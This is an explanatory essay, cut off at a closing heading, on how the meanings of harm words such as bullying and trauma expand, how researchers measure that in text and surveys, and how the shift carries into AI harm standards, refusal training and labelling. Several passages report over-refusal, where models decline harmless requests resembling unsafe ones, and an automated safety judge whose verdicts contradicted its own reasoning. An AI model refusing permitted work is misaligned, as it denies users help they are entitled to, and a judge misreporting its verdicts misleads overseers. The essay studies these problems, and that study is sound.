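# Expanding concepts of harm and the training of harmless AI models

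## What it means for a concept of harm to expand, and how models learn one

Concept creep is the gradual broadening of the meanings of harm-related words. Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, named the process in a 2016 *Psychological Inquiry* article about six concepts: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. He argued that all six had expanded over recent decades to cover new cases while still covering the original ones.

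Expanding concepts of harm matter to developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they train these models to avoid harm and somebody has to decide what harm is. A harm standard is the rule in force, written or implied by labels, for what counts as harmful in a model's training or testing. It is written at a particular time, in ordinary words such as "harassment" and "abuse". If those words later come to mean more to the model's users, or to the next group of people who label its data, the standard will no longer match how people use the words, even though nobody chose this.

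### Haslam's thesis and the six cases

Haslam contrasted his thesis with a 1993 essay by the American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who complained that the country was "defining deviancy down", treating as normal what it had once thought pathological. Haslam argued that psychology had done the reverse. *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus*, by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2016), reprinted long passages of Haslam's article, including its two central definitions, of vertical and horizontal expansion. A concept expands vertically when it comes to cover milder cases of the same kind, because someone lowers a threshold or relaxes a criterion. It expands horizontally when it comes to cover new kinds of cases or moves into a new setting. Haslam's example of horizontal expansion is "refugee", which once meant a person fleeing conflict and now also covers people displaced by an environmental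 catastrophe.

Bullying is the clearest example of both movements and is discussed separately below. The DSM, mentioned in the other cases, is the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry. The other five cases follow.

| Concept | Earlier core | New kinds of case | Milder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Physical or sexual mistreatment, chiefly of children by adults | Emotional abuse; conduct between adult partners; neglect | Conduct that looks innocuous to an observer, where the victim's perception decides |
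| Trauma | A physical injury to the brain | Psychological injury from a distressing event | Events that a person simply experiences as harmful, with lasting ill effects |
| Mental disorder | The seven groupings of the first DSM | Problems of eating, sleep, sexual function and childhood learning | "Spectrum" conditions such as cyclothymia, a less impairing relative of bipolar disorder |
| Addiction | Bodily dependence on a substance | Gambling, internet use | "Soft" addictions, closer to bad habits |
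| Prejudice | Hostility towards an outgroup, mainly racial | Prejudice over sexual orientation, gender identity, religion or appearance | Unconscious aversions; ambiguous slights |

The concept of trauma expanded in two steps. In 1980 the third edition of the DSM recognised post-traumatic stress disorder, which shifted the injury from the brain to the mind. The diagnosis still required an event that "would evoke significant symptoms of distress in almost everyone", and it excluded ordinary bereavement, business losses and marital conflict. A later definition from the US government's Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration dropped that requirement and relied on how the individual experienced the event. Haslam found the same shift to subjective criteria in several of the cases, along with more attention to harm by omission, such as neglect.

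The word "creep" sounds like a complaint, and Haidt, who was concerned with speech on university campuses, used it as one. Haslam was more guarded and wrote that each extension of the concept of prejudice was "arguably well justified". The definition also doesn't guarantee that a concept will expand. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* that a concept could also contract by losing its milder cases. The evidence from large bodies of text is mixed, so whoever maintains a harm standard should check each concept for expansion.

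### Bullying, criterion by criterion

The Norwegian psychologist Dan Olweus first defined bullying systematically in the 1970s, and he deliberately kept the definition narrow. It covered only aggression toward a child that was intentional, repeated and carried out by someone with more power, whether through numbers, size, strength, age, status or authority. As an article in The Conversation puts it, aggression that was inadvertent, happened once or came from an equal "might be harmful and unpleasant, but it was not bullying".

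The concept of bullying expanded vertically as researchers relaxed these conditions. Some counted a single act as bullying. Workplace research largely dropped the requirement of intent, and one reviewer observed in 2003 that "intent is typically not part of the definition". The power condition also loosened, first to include differences in popularity or technical skill, and then further, so that people now apply the word to aggression against equals and superiors. Haslam also included a shift toward letting victims decide. Olweus argued in 2013 that the targeted student should have the final say on whether a power imbalance exists, and other researchers would put victims' judgements above those of parents and teachers on whether bullying occurred at all.

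The concept of bullying expanded horizontally to include new settings and forms. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) lists three: adults' behaviour at work, exclusion (shunning someone rather than intimidating them), and online intimidation. The extension to workplaces dates roughly to 1992, when, according to the Workplace Bullying Institute, the English activist Andrea Adams coined "workplace bullying" in a book.

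It is not always clear whether an expansion is horizontal or vertical. Shunning is a new kind of case, but many people would also call it milder than a beating. In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam (2020) classify trauma's extension to vicarious experience as vertical, though a reader could as easily see it as a new kind of event. The distinction is still useful to anyone who writes rules, because a new setting needs a new category or example, while a milder case needs a decision about where an existing threshold sits.

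Tighter definitions also remain in use alongside the looser ones. Essex County Council's *Bullying in the workplace* states that bullying may be "a regular pattern of behaviour or a one-off incident" and may happen on social media, while the Workplace Bullying Institute's definition requires mistreatment to be repeated. A single sarcastic message in a group chat that unintentionally humiliates a colleague of equal rank would meet none of Olweus's criteria. It would also fall outside the Institute's definition because it happened only once, but it could well qualify under the council's. Three people who each applied a different one of these definitions when labelling the message for a model's training data would not all agree.

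### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a school district logs twice as many cases of bullying as it did ten years ago. Children may be treating one another worse. The district may also have started counting single insults, or opened an anonymous reporting line that picks up incidents that once went unrecorded. The number of logged cases is roughly the number of unpleasant incidents, times the share of them that the definition covers, times the share of those that someone reports. Doubling any one of these factors doubles the total, so it is impossible to tell from the total alone which one changed.

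A word can also become more prominent without becoming broader in meaning. Newspapers can print "bullying" far more often, perhaps because the topic has become a political issue, while still meaning exactly what Olweus meant. Prominence and breadth may well influence each other, but a count of mentions measures only prominence.

Researchers and commentators often fail to distinguish between these. The Conversation's article describes a survey that linked recent bullying to self-harm and distress among young women. The women reported whether they had been bullied, but the survey didn't define the word, so its results depend on what each respondent took it to mean. Haslam and colleagues observe that rising rates of psychiatric diagnosis may result from broader categories. McGrath and Haslam note that attention to abuse, harassment and trauma has grown in the West despite evidence that life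 there is becoming safer.

The operator of a chatbot can make the same mistake. If the share of conversations flagged as harassment rises over a year, users may be behaving worse, the flagging software may have improved, or the people who supply its labels may have started to count milder remarks as harassment. Only worse behavior would be a reason to restrict what users can do.

### How a model comes by a harm standard

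A language model acquires its harm standard in stages, and different people contribute to each, often years apart.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists what went into the collection for OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish their data: web pages, academic papers, Wikipedia, mathematics and code. The smaller versions trained on 4 trillion tokens (word fragments) and the largest on 6 trillion. A model can pick up ideas of harm from this text without anyone labelling anything as harmful. If the pages it trains on call a single cruel message bullying, the model will tend to associate the two. These ideas come from the people who wrote the text, and they also depend on which text the developers select. For OLMo 2, an automatic classifier kept only the top tenth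 of the web pages by estimated quality. The collection date also limits which uses of a word the model can learn. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that one set of pages for the successor model came from a crawl between September 2024 and June 2025, so that set misses any later shift in usage.

A written policy comes next, and here particular people do decide what harm is. OpenAI publishes a general account of intended model behaviour called the Model Spec. Dozens of employees have contributed text to it, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and staff from several departments approve the changes. The writers usually aim up to three months ahead of what current models do, and they acknowledge that training may lag behind their revisions. So a company's written standard can differ from the one its current model has learned. For areas such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing,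 OpenAI also keeps more detailed specifications that separate safe outputs from unsafe ones.

Developers then need examples. In the simplest form of refusal training, they collect requests labelled unsafe, attach a short refusal to each, and train the model to reproduce it. *TAP* (2026), a paper on a newer type of text generator, describes this method, using unsafe requests from public collections. A model's refusal target is the set of requests that training teaches it to decline. Models trained this way can also decline harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Declining a request that the harm standard permits is called over-refusal. To guard against it, *TAP* adds two collections of benign prompts that are similar to common triggers for refusal.

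The label on each example reflects the judgement of whoever applied it, and that judgement carries over when later projects reuse the label. *GLiGuard* (2026) trains a safety filter on WildGuardTrain, a 2024 collection of prompts and responses that human annotators marked as safe or unsafe. It keeps those labels unchanged and uses GPT-4.1, a commercial model, to sort the unsafe items into 14 categories of harm, so its training data combines human and model judgements. An unrelated project, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), bases its safety training in many languages on 2,500 harmful prompts from the same collection.

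Labels of safe and unsafe can't show that one acceptable answer is better than another, so developers also use preference judgements, in which a judge picks the better of two answers to the same request. In safety training, the preferred answer is often a refusal and the rejected one an answer that complied. The judge may be a person, though developers increasingly use another model. In January 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a new version of its governing document for the model, which it calls a constitution. Claude uses the constitution to generate training conversations, write responses and rank them. The rankings can be used to train later versions, so how a current model interprets the constitution can affect how its successor does.

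In an early version of the pipeline behind *How I Aligned Your Model*, a safety-trained automated judge sometimes described a text as harmful in its reasoning and then returned the opposite verdict. The researchers fixed this by asking for a yes or no on each criterion separately and combining the answers in code. The fault would have been hard to tell from a real disagreement about harm if they had looked only at the verdicts.

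Because nobody can judge every answer a model might give, developers commonly train a reward model, a second model that turns such judgements into a score for any new answer. They then adjust the main model towards high-scoring answers, a process known as reinforcement learning. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety, *s*, and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and multiplies them:

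*r* = *h* × *s*

A response that definitely violates the policy gets a safety score of zero and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal that directs the user to something useful can still receive a fair reward. The aim is to replace flat refusals with safe completions, which are answers that help as much as the harm standard allows.

An invented example shows how sensitive this is to the standard. Suppose a detailed answer to a borderline question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, for a product of 0.54. A refusal with good alternatives scores 0.5 and 1, for a product of 0.50, so training favours the detailed answer. If the policy becomes slightly stricter about the same material and the detailed answer's safety score drops to 0.5, its product falls to 0.45 and training favours the refusal. A small vertical expansion in the standard therefore reverses the behaviour,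 even though the request and the answer are unchanged.

Safety tests come last, and they have their own standard of harm. *TAP* trains on HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, while *How I Aligned Your Model* uses it only for testing. If a developer's tests come from the same years and the same sort of annotators as the training data, they mostly show whether the model learned the standard in that data, and they are poorly suited to showing that the standard is outdated. OpenAI acknowledges a related effect. Its newer models comply better with the Model Spec than its older ones, and the company regards most of the gain as real, but a small part comes from measuring old models against policies written after their training.

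The person who maintains a model's harm standard inherits all of these layers and has to answer three questions. What should the model refuse, given that reasonable people disagree about what counts as "bullying" or "abuse"? How long do labels and tests remain valid after the people who made them have moved on? Should the model follow when the surrounding culture recognizes a new harm or broadens its definition of an old one?

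## Measuring whether harm words have changed over the decades

All three questions rest on the assumption that harm words have changed in meaning. Researchers can't ask people in 1975 what they would have called bullying, so they study what people wrote at the time. They compare the words that appeared around "bullying" then with the words that appear around it now. Words with similar meanings tend to appear near similar words, so when the words around a term change, its meaning has probably changed too.

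Most of the evidence comes from two measures, semantic breadth and semantic severity. Semantic breadth is how varied a word's contexts are, and researchers usually interpret a rise in it as horizontal expansion. Semantic severity is how negative and emotionally intense the surrounding words are, and researchers interpret a fall in it as vertical expansion.

Most of the studies come from Haslam's group in Melbourne and draw on the same two collections of text. One contains 871,340 abstracts from 875 psychology journals. The other combines two archives of American English and consists mainly of magazines, newspapers and spoken language, with some fiction.

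### How to compute breadth

*Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English* (Vylomova and Haslam, 2021) measured the breadth of five words: addiction, bullying, harassment, prejudice and trauma. The method had four steps, repeated for each word and decade.

1. Train a program to represent every word as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Then continue the training on each decade's text separately, so that the vectors reflect that decade.
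2. Pick 50 sentences at random that contain the target word.
3. In each sentence, take up to nine words on either side of the target and average their vectors. The result stands for that one context.
4. Compare every context with every other by cosine similarity, a number that is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Average the results, then repeat the sampling ten times to even out chance.

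Breadth follows from that average:

breadth = 1 − average cosine similarity

Suppose three sentences about bullying from the 1980s all concern schools, and their three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average is 0.7, so breadth is 0.3. Three sentences from the 2010s concern a playground, an office and a group chat. Their pairs have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.5, so breadth has risen to 0.5. This two-thirds increase means the contexts have become more varied. It doesn't measure how many more incidents now count as bullying, because the calculation only compares sentences.

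### Broader in the journals, often narrower on Reddit

The five words changed in different ways. In the psychology abstracts, "addiction" has broadened gradually since the 1970s. "Harassment" broadened most between the 1980s and the 1990s and then levelled off, though it appears so rarely in the 1980s abstracts that the estimate for that decade is uncertain. "Bullying" broadened from the 1990s to the 2000s and narrowed again in the 2010s. "Trauma" and "prejudice" have hardly changed since the 1990s. Vylomova and Haslam see an overall trend towards broadening, but they concede that the individual words did not follow it consistently or linearly. In general text the changes were weaker. "Bullying" stayed about as broad and "addiction" broadened slightly, while "prejudice" kept broadening after it had begun to narrow in the journals.

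To identify the new contexts, which a breadth score doesn't show, the two researchers listed each word's nearest neighbours (the words with the most similar vectors) for each decade. In abstracts from the 1980s, the neighbours of "addiction" included "heroin", "narcotic" and "methadone", and by the 2010s they also included "internet", "cybersex" and "gaming". In general writing, however, "addiction" moved closer to opiates, with "painkiller" and "overdose" among its neighbours in the 2010s. In the journals, "prejudice" moved closer to "micro-insult" and "micro-assault" even though its breadth barely changed. Content policy writers would probably learn more from these lists than from the breadth scores.

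Haslam's group extended the work to general American text in 2021, testing "addiction", "bullying", "empathy", "racism" and "trauma". They report that "trauma" and "addiction" broadened there too, though less strikingly than in the journals. In the University of Melbourne's *What is trauma?*, Haslam describes research on "trauma" in which the word's meaning widened from 1970 to the late 2010s in news, fiction and academic articles. This does not fit well with the nearly flat line in the study of five words. The choice of starting date probably explains part of the difference, since all five words changed less after the 1990s.

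"Trauma" also shows that a word's prominence and breadth can change by very different amounts. Haslam and McGrath (2020), in *The Creeping Concept of Trauma*, found that the word's share of the text in psychology abstracts was almost 25 times as high in 2018 as in the 1970s. Its share of all words in English-language books tripled between 1970 and 2000. But "addiction" changed more than "trauma" on the breadth measure.

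Most people who talk to a chatbot write more like people on a forum than like the edited prose of magazines and newspapers. In *A Computational Analysis of the Emergence of Therapy-speak in Social Media*, Iacob and Uban (2026) compared psychology abstracts from 2010 onwards with Reddit comments from general forums and psychology forums. They tested 13 terms, including newer ones such as "gaslighting" and "triggered". They used BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, and fitted a straight line through each term's yearly similarity scores. Nine terms broadened in the abstracts, three in the general forums and four in the psychology forums, while the rest narrowed in each source.

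The two studies share five words:

| Word | Abstracts since the 1990s (Vylomova and Haslam) | Abstracts from 2010 (Iacob and Uban) | General Reddit from 2010 | Psychology forums from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Broadened | Broadened | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Bullying | Broadened, then narrowed in the 2010s | Broadened | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Harassment | Broadened | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
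| Prejudice | Roughly static | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Trauma | Roughly static | Broadened | Broadened | Narrowed |

The results for "bullying" conflict even where the years overlap. Vylomova and Haslam found that its meaning narrowed in psychology abstracts during the 2010s. Iacob and Uban extended the same collection to 2025 and found that it broadened from 2010. They also used a different language model and a smaller window of surrounding words, so it's hard to tell whether the later end date or one of these changes produced the reversal. Iacob and Uban sort terms by the direction of their trend lines, but some of the trends are uneven. They class "gaslighting" and "imposter" as highly volatile because the scores for both words in the abstracts fluctuated so much.

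A word's breadth score can also fall while its meaning expands. Around 2010, Reddit users wrote "toxic" near words such as "chemical" and "health". From 2015 they increasingly wrote it near "masculinity" and "relationship", and their use of the word rose sharply. Extending a word from poisons to people looks like a clear horizontal expansion. Yet the breadth of "toxic" in general comments fell over the period, presumably because the new sense became so common that the others made up a much smaller share of its uses. A developer who looked only at the breadth score would have concluded that the word had become more restricted.

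### Severity and the vocabulary of illness

Breadth can't separate a milder case from a new kind of case. To get at milder cases, Baes, Vylomova and colleagues (2023), in *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*, devised a severity index. They took the five words on each side of every use of "trauma", after removing function words such as "the", and looked them up in a published set of ratings. In that set, 1,827 Americans had rated 13,915 English words for valence, from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy), and for arousal, from 1 (calm) to 9 (excited). The researchers reversed the valence scale so that unpleasant words score high, and added the two numbers:

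severity of a word = reversed valence + arousal

The severity of "trauma" in a given year is the average score of all its neighbours, with repeated words counted each time. "War" scores 13.04, "murder" 13.76, "peace" 5.90 and "calm" 3.78. If the neighbours in one year were only "war" and "murder", the index would be 13.40. If they were "war" and "peace" the next year, it would drop to 9.47. The published word scores were calculated by subtracting valence from 9. Correctly reversing a 1-to-9 scale means subtracting from 10, which would add one point to every word's score and leave any trend unchanged.

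The study period, 1970 to 2017, covers 825,628 of the 871,340 abstracts, and "trauma" occurs in them 25,382 times. The words around it became milder from 1974, the first year with enough data, but the trend was slight. Time accounted for about 7% of the variation in the index, and the confidence interval for the standardised slope ran from −0.60 to −0.003, which only just excludes zero. When the researchers kept only the nouns, because writers usually name traumatic events with nouns, the trend was somewhat clearer, and time accounted for about 12% of the variation.

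Baes and colleagues also found that when psychologists used "trauma" more often, the words around it tended to be milder in later years, even after allowing for the general trend and the index's past values. The group had earlier found a similar relationship between a word's frequency and the breadth of its meaning. Haslam's explanation is that a successful concept attracts researchers, who apply it to new topics. That's plausible, but the test shows only that one measure helps predict the other. A growing concern with harm in the wider culture could drive both.

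Xiao and colleagues found that "anxiety" and "depression" took on more severe meanings in both the abstracts and general text. They had expected these words to become milder too, because critics had long complained that people use them for ordinary worry and sadness. The trend was strongest for "anxiety" in the abstracts, where time accounted for 73% of the variation in severity. For "depression", time accounted for 15% of the variation in the abstracts and 34% in general text.

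A change in the words used near "anxiety" may explain this. In the 1970s psychologists most often wrote it near words about measurement, such as "test", "scale" and "score". In later decades "depression", "disorder" and "symptom" became common neighbours, with severity scores of 11.8, 10.1 and 9.8 against an average of 7.9 for all neighbours. Clinical words like these raise the index whether the person is gravely ill or slightly worried. Someone who describes nerves before an exam as "symptoms of an anxiety disorder" therefore stretches the concept to a milder case while raising its severity score. Xiao and colleagues accept that vertical expansion may sometimes happen this way, though they prefer to call their finding pathologizing, which means treating ordinary states as illness.

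Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2023), in *Semantic Shifts in Mental Health-Related Concepts*, tried to separate the two processes. They studied six everyday terms (addiction, anger, distress, grief, stress and worry) and added a second index, the share of a term's neighbours that come from a list of 17 illness words such as "diagnosis" and "symptom". Words on that list averaged 8.92 for severity, about a point above the usual neighbours of the six terms, so any growth in medical language pushes severity up. In the psychology abstracts, the severity of "stress" rose over the decades, but it fell once the researchers held the share of illness words constant. With that adjustment, four of the six terms became milder in each collection, while "distress" did not become milder in either.

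*Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* (Pisl, Bucur and Podina, 2025) applied the severity index to the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million New York Times articles from 1970 to 2023. Severity rose for "depression", but "anxiety" and "trauma" showed no clear trend. The decline that Baes and colleagues had found for "trauma" in psychology journals therefore did not appear in the newspaper. The researchers then scored each passage by how closely its vocabulary resembled that of mental health discussion. Once the model included this score, the rise for "depression" was no longer statistically significant. Journalists also write about depressions in the economy and the weather. As they came to use the word more often for the illness, the words around it became more severe on average, even if articles described the illness no more severely than before.

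Pisl and colleagues found a decline in severity for the names of specific disorders, such as schizophrenia and anorexia, when they pooled 190 of them. But of the 19 names used often enough to examine individually, 18 showed no trend and one became more severe. The pooled decline may therefore come from a change in which disorders the newspaper covers. For "trauma", the textbook case of vertical expansion, the only evidence from the severity index is a slight trend in one genre of writing.

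### Tests with planted changes

No historical record lists how much each word really changed, so researchers can't check their scores against the right answers. In *LSC-Eval*, Baes, Merx and colleagues (2025) instead planted changes of known size in real text and tested whether the measures detected them. They used the SIBling framework, which members of the same group had published the year before. It separates three dimensions of change: sentiment (how positive or negative a word's connotations are), intensity (how emotionally charged they are) and breadth. The older severity index adds the first two together, which can hide differences between them. In the study of "trauma", for example, valence (sentiment) changed significantly across all the neighbouring words but arousal (intensity) didn't, while among the nouns alone, only arousal changed significantly.

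The tests covered "abuse", "anxiety", "depression", "mental health", "mental illness" and "trauma". For sentiment, the researchers had GPT-4o, a commercial language model, write a more positive and a more negative version of about 36,000 sentences from psychology abstracts. For intensity, it wrote stronger and weaker versions of about 40,000. To simulate broader meaning, the researchers took sentences about related concepts and replaced the related term with the target term. They then mixed the altered sentences with real ones, so that altered sentences made up between 20% and 100% of each sample.

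Scores on all three dimensions moved in the intended direction as the share of altered sentences grew. When the researchers shuffled the sentences so that every sample had the same mixture, the trend disappeared, as expected. A leading general-purpose detector of changes in word meaning did much worse, missing the artificial changes in sentiment and intensity and detecting the artificial broadening for only two of the six terms. A developer who picked that detector because it tops the usual rankings would probably miss vertical expansion.

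The success of the tailored measures is good evidence that they respond to the property they compute, but weaker evidence that they track concept creep. GPT-4o changed the emotional tone of sentences, which is what the sentiment and intensity scores measure. Those scores don't show whether a writer applies "trauma" to a plane crash or to a missed promotion, since people can describe either event in violent or dry language. Baes and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the borrowed contexts may not suit the target word. Their test simulated broadening but not narrowing, which most of the Reddit results concern.

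### Which texts, and whose English

Abstracts dominate this research partly because copyright kept the Melbourne group from using full articles. Specialists write abstracts in a compressed, formal style, whereas a Reddit comment may be a joke or a complaint. Iacob and Uban note that the gap between their collections could reflect these conventions as well as any difference in how experts and lay people understand the words. The psychology forums fall between the other two collections on several measures. Since the format is the same across Reddit, this suggests that subject matter and community explain part of the gap.

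The mix of texts in a collection can also change over time. Suppose the words near "anxiety" average 9 for severity in clinical articles and 7 in all others. If clinical articles grow from 20% to 40% of the uses, the overall average rises from 7.4 to 7.8 even if no psychologist writes differently. Xiao and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results. The general collection also changes in make-up, because it combines an archive that runs from the 1810s to the early 2000s with another that begins in 1990. Vylomova and Haslam suspect that combining the two accounts for part of the apparent change in "trauma".

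All of these studies concern English, so they provide no evidence about harm words for chatbot users who write in Hindi or Portuguese. The non-academic text outside Reddit is also all American. The severity index depends on ratings that Americans gave once, for a list published in 2013, and researchers apply those ratings to sentences from 1970. Some of the rated words may have changed connotation between those dates. Xiao and colleagues think it implausible that English words in general have grown more severe. This is a fair defence of a long-run trend, but a weaker one for any single word.

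### Practices that acquire a moral charge

Measures of breadth and severity both start from a harm word. But people can also come to see a practice as wrong without harm words changing in meaning, as happened with smoking. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistMoral, a tool that traces such changes for more than 20,000 concepts over 150 years.

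The tool builds on experiments in which people read a word and give the first words that come to mind. For "smoking", they give "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad". The moral relevance of a concept is roughly the share of such responses that are moral terms, and its moral polarity is the balance of positive moral terms against negative ones. Because nobody ran these experiments in 1900, the researchers estimate the missing associations from how often words occur together in old texts and from language-model vectors. A neural network then converts the result into scores.

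The estimates of moral relevance correlate at about 0.67 with the results of the real experiments, which date from 2011 to 2018, so they capture a little under half of the variation between concepts. For earlier decades, only indirect checks are possible. For example, Ramezani and colleagues found that the parties to a conflict score as more morally loaded in wartime than in peacetime, as one would expect, though the difference is small. A developer could use scores like these to look for topics on which public attitudes have hardened but for which the harm standard has no category. Tracking only a list of established harm words would not reveal those topics.

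### What a developer can infer from a score

Suppose a developer finds that the breadth of "harassment" in forum posts has risen from 0.3 to 0.5 in ten years. The developer can infer that people on those forums now write about harassment in more varied contexts. A list of the word's nearest neighbours gives some idea of what the new contexts are. If they involve group chats or delivery drivers, for example, the sensible next step is to check whether the written policy and the safety tests contain any such cases. The rise also suggests that old and new training text may teach a model different associations, though only testing the model can establish whether it learned them.

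The choice of text matters more than the choice of formula. A developer would expect "addiction" to be broadening based on the psychology abstracts, but narrowing based on Reddit. Text that resembles what the model's users write is a better guide to what they mean. Even then, a result for one word doesn't justify a general adjustment to the harm standard, because the results for the five words in the table differed so much.

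Neither measure identifies the threshold at which a harm word applies. A breadth of 0.5 doesn't show whether a single rude message now counts as harassment, and no formula converts a rise in breadth into a number of extra requests that a model should decline. A falling severity score doesn't identify the threshold either, since it may reflect calmer prose about the same events. Both scores are averages over whoever wrote the text. The same rise could come from everyone using the word a little more freely or from a small, prolific group using it much more freely, and these would call for different policy responses.

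Changes in written rules can be checked more directly. Haslam and colleagues describe a 2020 review by Fabiano and Haslam of studies that had diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM. The review found no general loosening of criteria between the 1980 and 2013 editions, contrary to what critics had charged, although some diagnoses had clearly expanded, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A developer can test a harm standard the same way, by applying last year's version and this year's to the same thousand messages and counting the verdicts that change.

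## How concepts of harm differ between groups of people, and who labels the data

Surveys can show whether two people living at the same time would call the same incident bullying. Measures taken from text can't, because they average over everyone who wrote it. In these surveys, psychologists describe many incidents and ask each participant whether the word applies to each one. The answers show the participant's concept breadth, which is the range of cases they count as a particular harm. People who label training data also differ in concept breadth, and this affects the labels that developers use to train models.

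### The Harm Concept Breadth Scale

McGrath and Haslam built the Harm Concept Breadth Scale for four of Haslam's six concepts: bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. They left out abuse and addiction, which might overlap with the others. After reviewing how researchers had defined each concept over time, they wrote 66 vignettes of 30 to 50 words that covered both new kinds of cases and milder ones. In one, colleagues sometimes still play pranks on a saleswoman who has asked them to stop. In another, a fifteen-year-old finds it hard to make friends after his family moves to another state. Participants rated statements such as "I believe this is an example of bullying" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

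A group of 350 American online workers rated the vignettes. McGrath and Haslam used half of the responses to discard weak vignettes, such as those whose ratings correlated poorly with the rest, until ten remained for each concept. They then used the other half to confirm that the 40 remaining vignettes gave consistent results. A person's score is the average of their 40 ratings.

People with a broad concept of one harm tended to have broad concepts of the others. Correlations between the four concepts ranged from 0.29 to 0.47, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This supports the idea of a general but loose tendency to define harm broadly. A labeller who applies "prejudice" broadly may still apply "mental disorder" narrowly, so a developer would have to check each category separately.

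### Who has broader concepts

McGrath and Haslam tested the finished scale on 301 American online workers and 339 Australian psychology students. Politically liberal participants had broader concepts of harm in both groups, but the correlation was 0.40 among the Americans and only 0.16 among the students. Politics therefore accounts for 16% of the variation in breadth among the Americans (the square of the correlation) and under 3% among the students. Women scored 0.18 points higher than men in the American sample and 0.27 points higher in the Australian one.

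Critics of concept creep often associate broad concepts with fragility, and results from the scale lend some support to this view. Among the students, breadth correlated at 0.20 with negative emotionality, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, and about as strongly, at 0.21, with empathic concern for others. The American workers completed a measure of justice sensitivity, or how readily people notice and react to unfairness. Breadth correlated at 0.18 with sensitivity to injustice against other people, but at only 0.03 with sensitivity to injustice against oneself.

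That last result differs from an earlier one. In 2019 McGrath, Haslam and three colleagues ran two studies, with 276 and 309 participants, using a preliminary set of 24 items on abuse, bullying, prejudice and trauma. In those studies, broader concepts of harm were associated with both kinds of sensitivity. The 2020 scale is better, because for the first one the researchers had decided in advance which items were "narrow" and which "broad". Still, the link appeared with one set of items and not with the other, so the two results together are weak evidence for or against the idea that people with broad concepts are thin-skinned.

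Two later instruments are closer to what a labeller does. Tse and Haslam (2023), in *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts*, measured vertical and horizontal breadth separately. For the vertical scale, they wrote five versions of each case, from clearly ordinary to clearly disordered, and participants marked which of the five people had a mental disorder. This directly measures where a person draws the line, and a developer could do the same with five versions of an insulting message. Pratt, Jones and colleagues, in *The words can harm scale*, asked 956 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "I could be left emotionally scarred by something I read". Since chatbots mostly produce words, the belief that words can harm is probably more relevant to chatbot labels than a person's concept of trauma is.

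The table gives correlations with a broader concept of harm or a stronger belief that words can harm. A dash means the researchers did not report the comparison.

| | Four harms, US workers | Four harms, Australian students | Mental disorder, range of conditions (two US samples) | Mental disorder, severity threshold (two US samples) | Words can harm, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal politics | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.17 and 0.14 | No clear link | 0.29 |
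| Being a woman | Broader | Broader | No clear link | No clear link | 0.19 |
| Empathic concern | – | 0.21 | – | – | 0.32 |
| Greater age | −0.10, not significant | – | −0.11, not significant, and −0.19 | 0.00 and −0.15 | −0.10 |

In Tse and Haslam's samples, liberals counted more kinds of condition as disorders than conservatives did, but they didn't set a detectably lower threshold for severity. If that held for other harms, political disagreement among labellers would be mostly about which categories belong in the harm standard. But the finding covers only one concept in one country, so a developer shouldn't rely on it. Pratt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the belief that words can harm and support for censorship from above, which is stronger than anything in the table. People who disagree about what is harmful may disagree even more about what a model should refuse.

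### Harms that concern conservatives

The political left often talks about bullying, prejudice and trauma, so the link with liberal politics could come from the choice of concepts. In *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, Harper, Purser and Baguley added three topics that concern conservatives more: terrorism, sexual deviance and personal responsibility (how far people are to blame for their own misfortunes). The 592 British and 621 American participants rated how well each example fitted its category, from 0 to 100.

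Conservatives gave higher ratings on the conservative topics and liberals on the liberal ones. Among the Americans, the median rating for disruptive protest as terrorism was 61 for conservatives and 30 for liberals. For examples of homophobia as prejudice, it was 32 for conservatives and 74 for liberals. The pattern was about twice as strong in the American sample as in the British one. But the British survey was done in 2017 and the American one in 2021, so either the country or the year could explain the difference.

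The symmetry isn't complete. Within terrorism, only protest fitted the prediction, and Harper and colleagues report that liberals had the broader concept of political violence. Liberals were more willing to describe first-hand victimisation as trauma, but less willing to use the word for second-hand exposure or everyday setbacks. Some of the conservative topics may also not be concepts of harm. A participant who rates sex between two men as "deviant" may disapprove of it without thinking that anyone suffers, and blaming the poor for their poverty isn't a judgement about harm.

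Even so, the study suggests that labellers differ in what they consider harmful, not just in how strict they are. A conservative might flag a request for help with occupying a museum and allow a joke about gay people, while a liberal might do the reverse. The two could flag the same number of items but agree on hardly any of them.

### Age, generation and country

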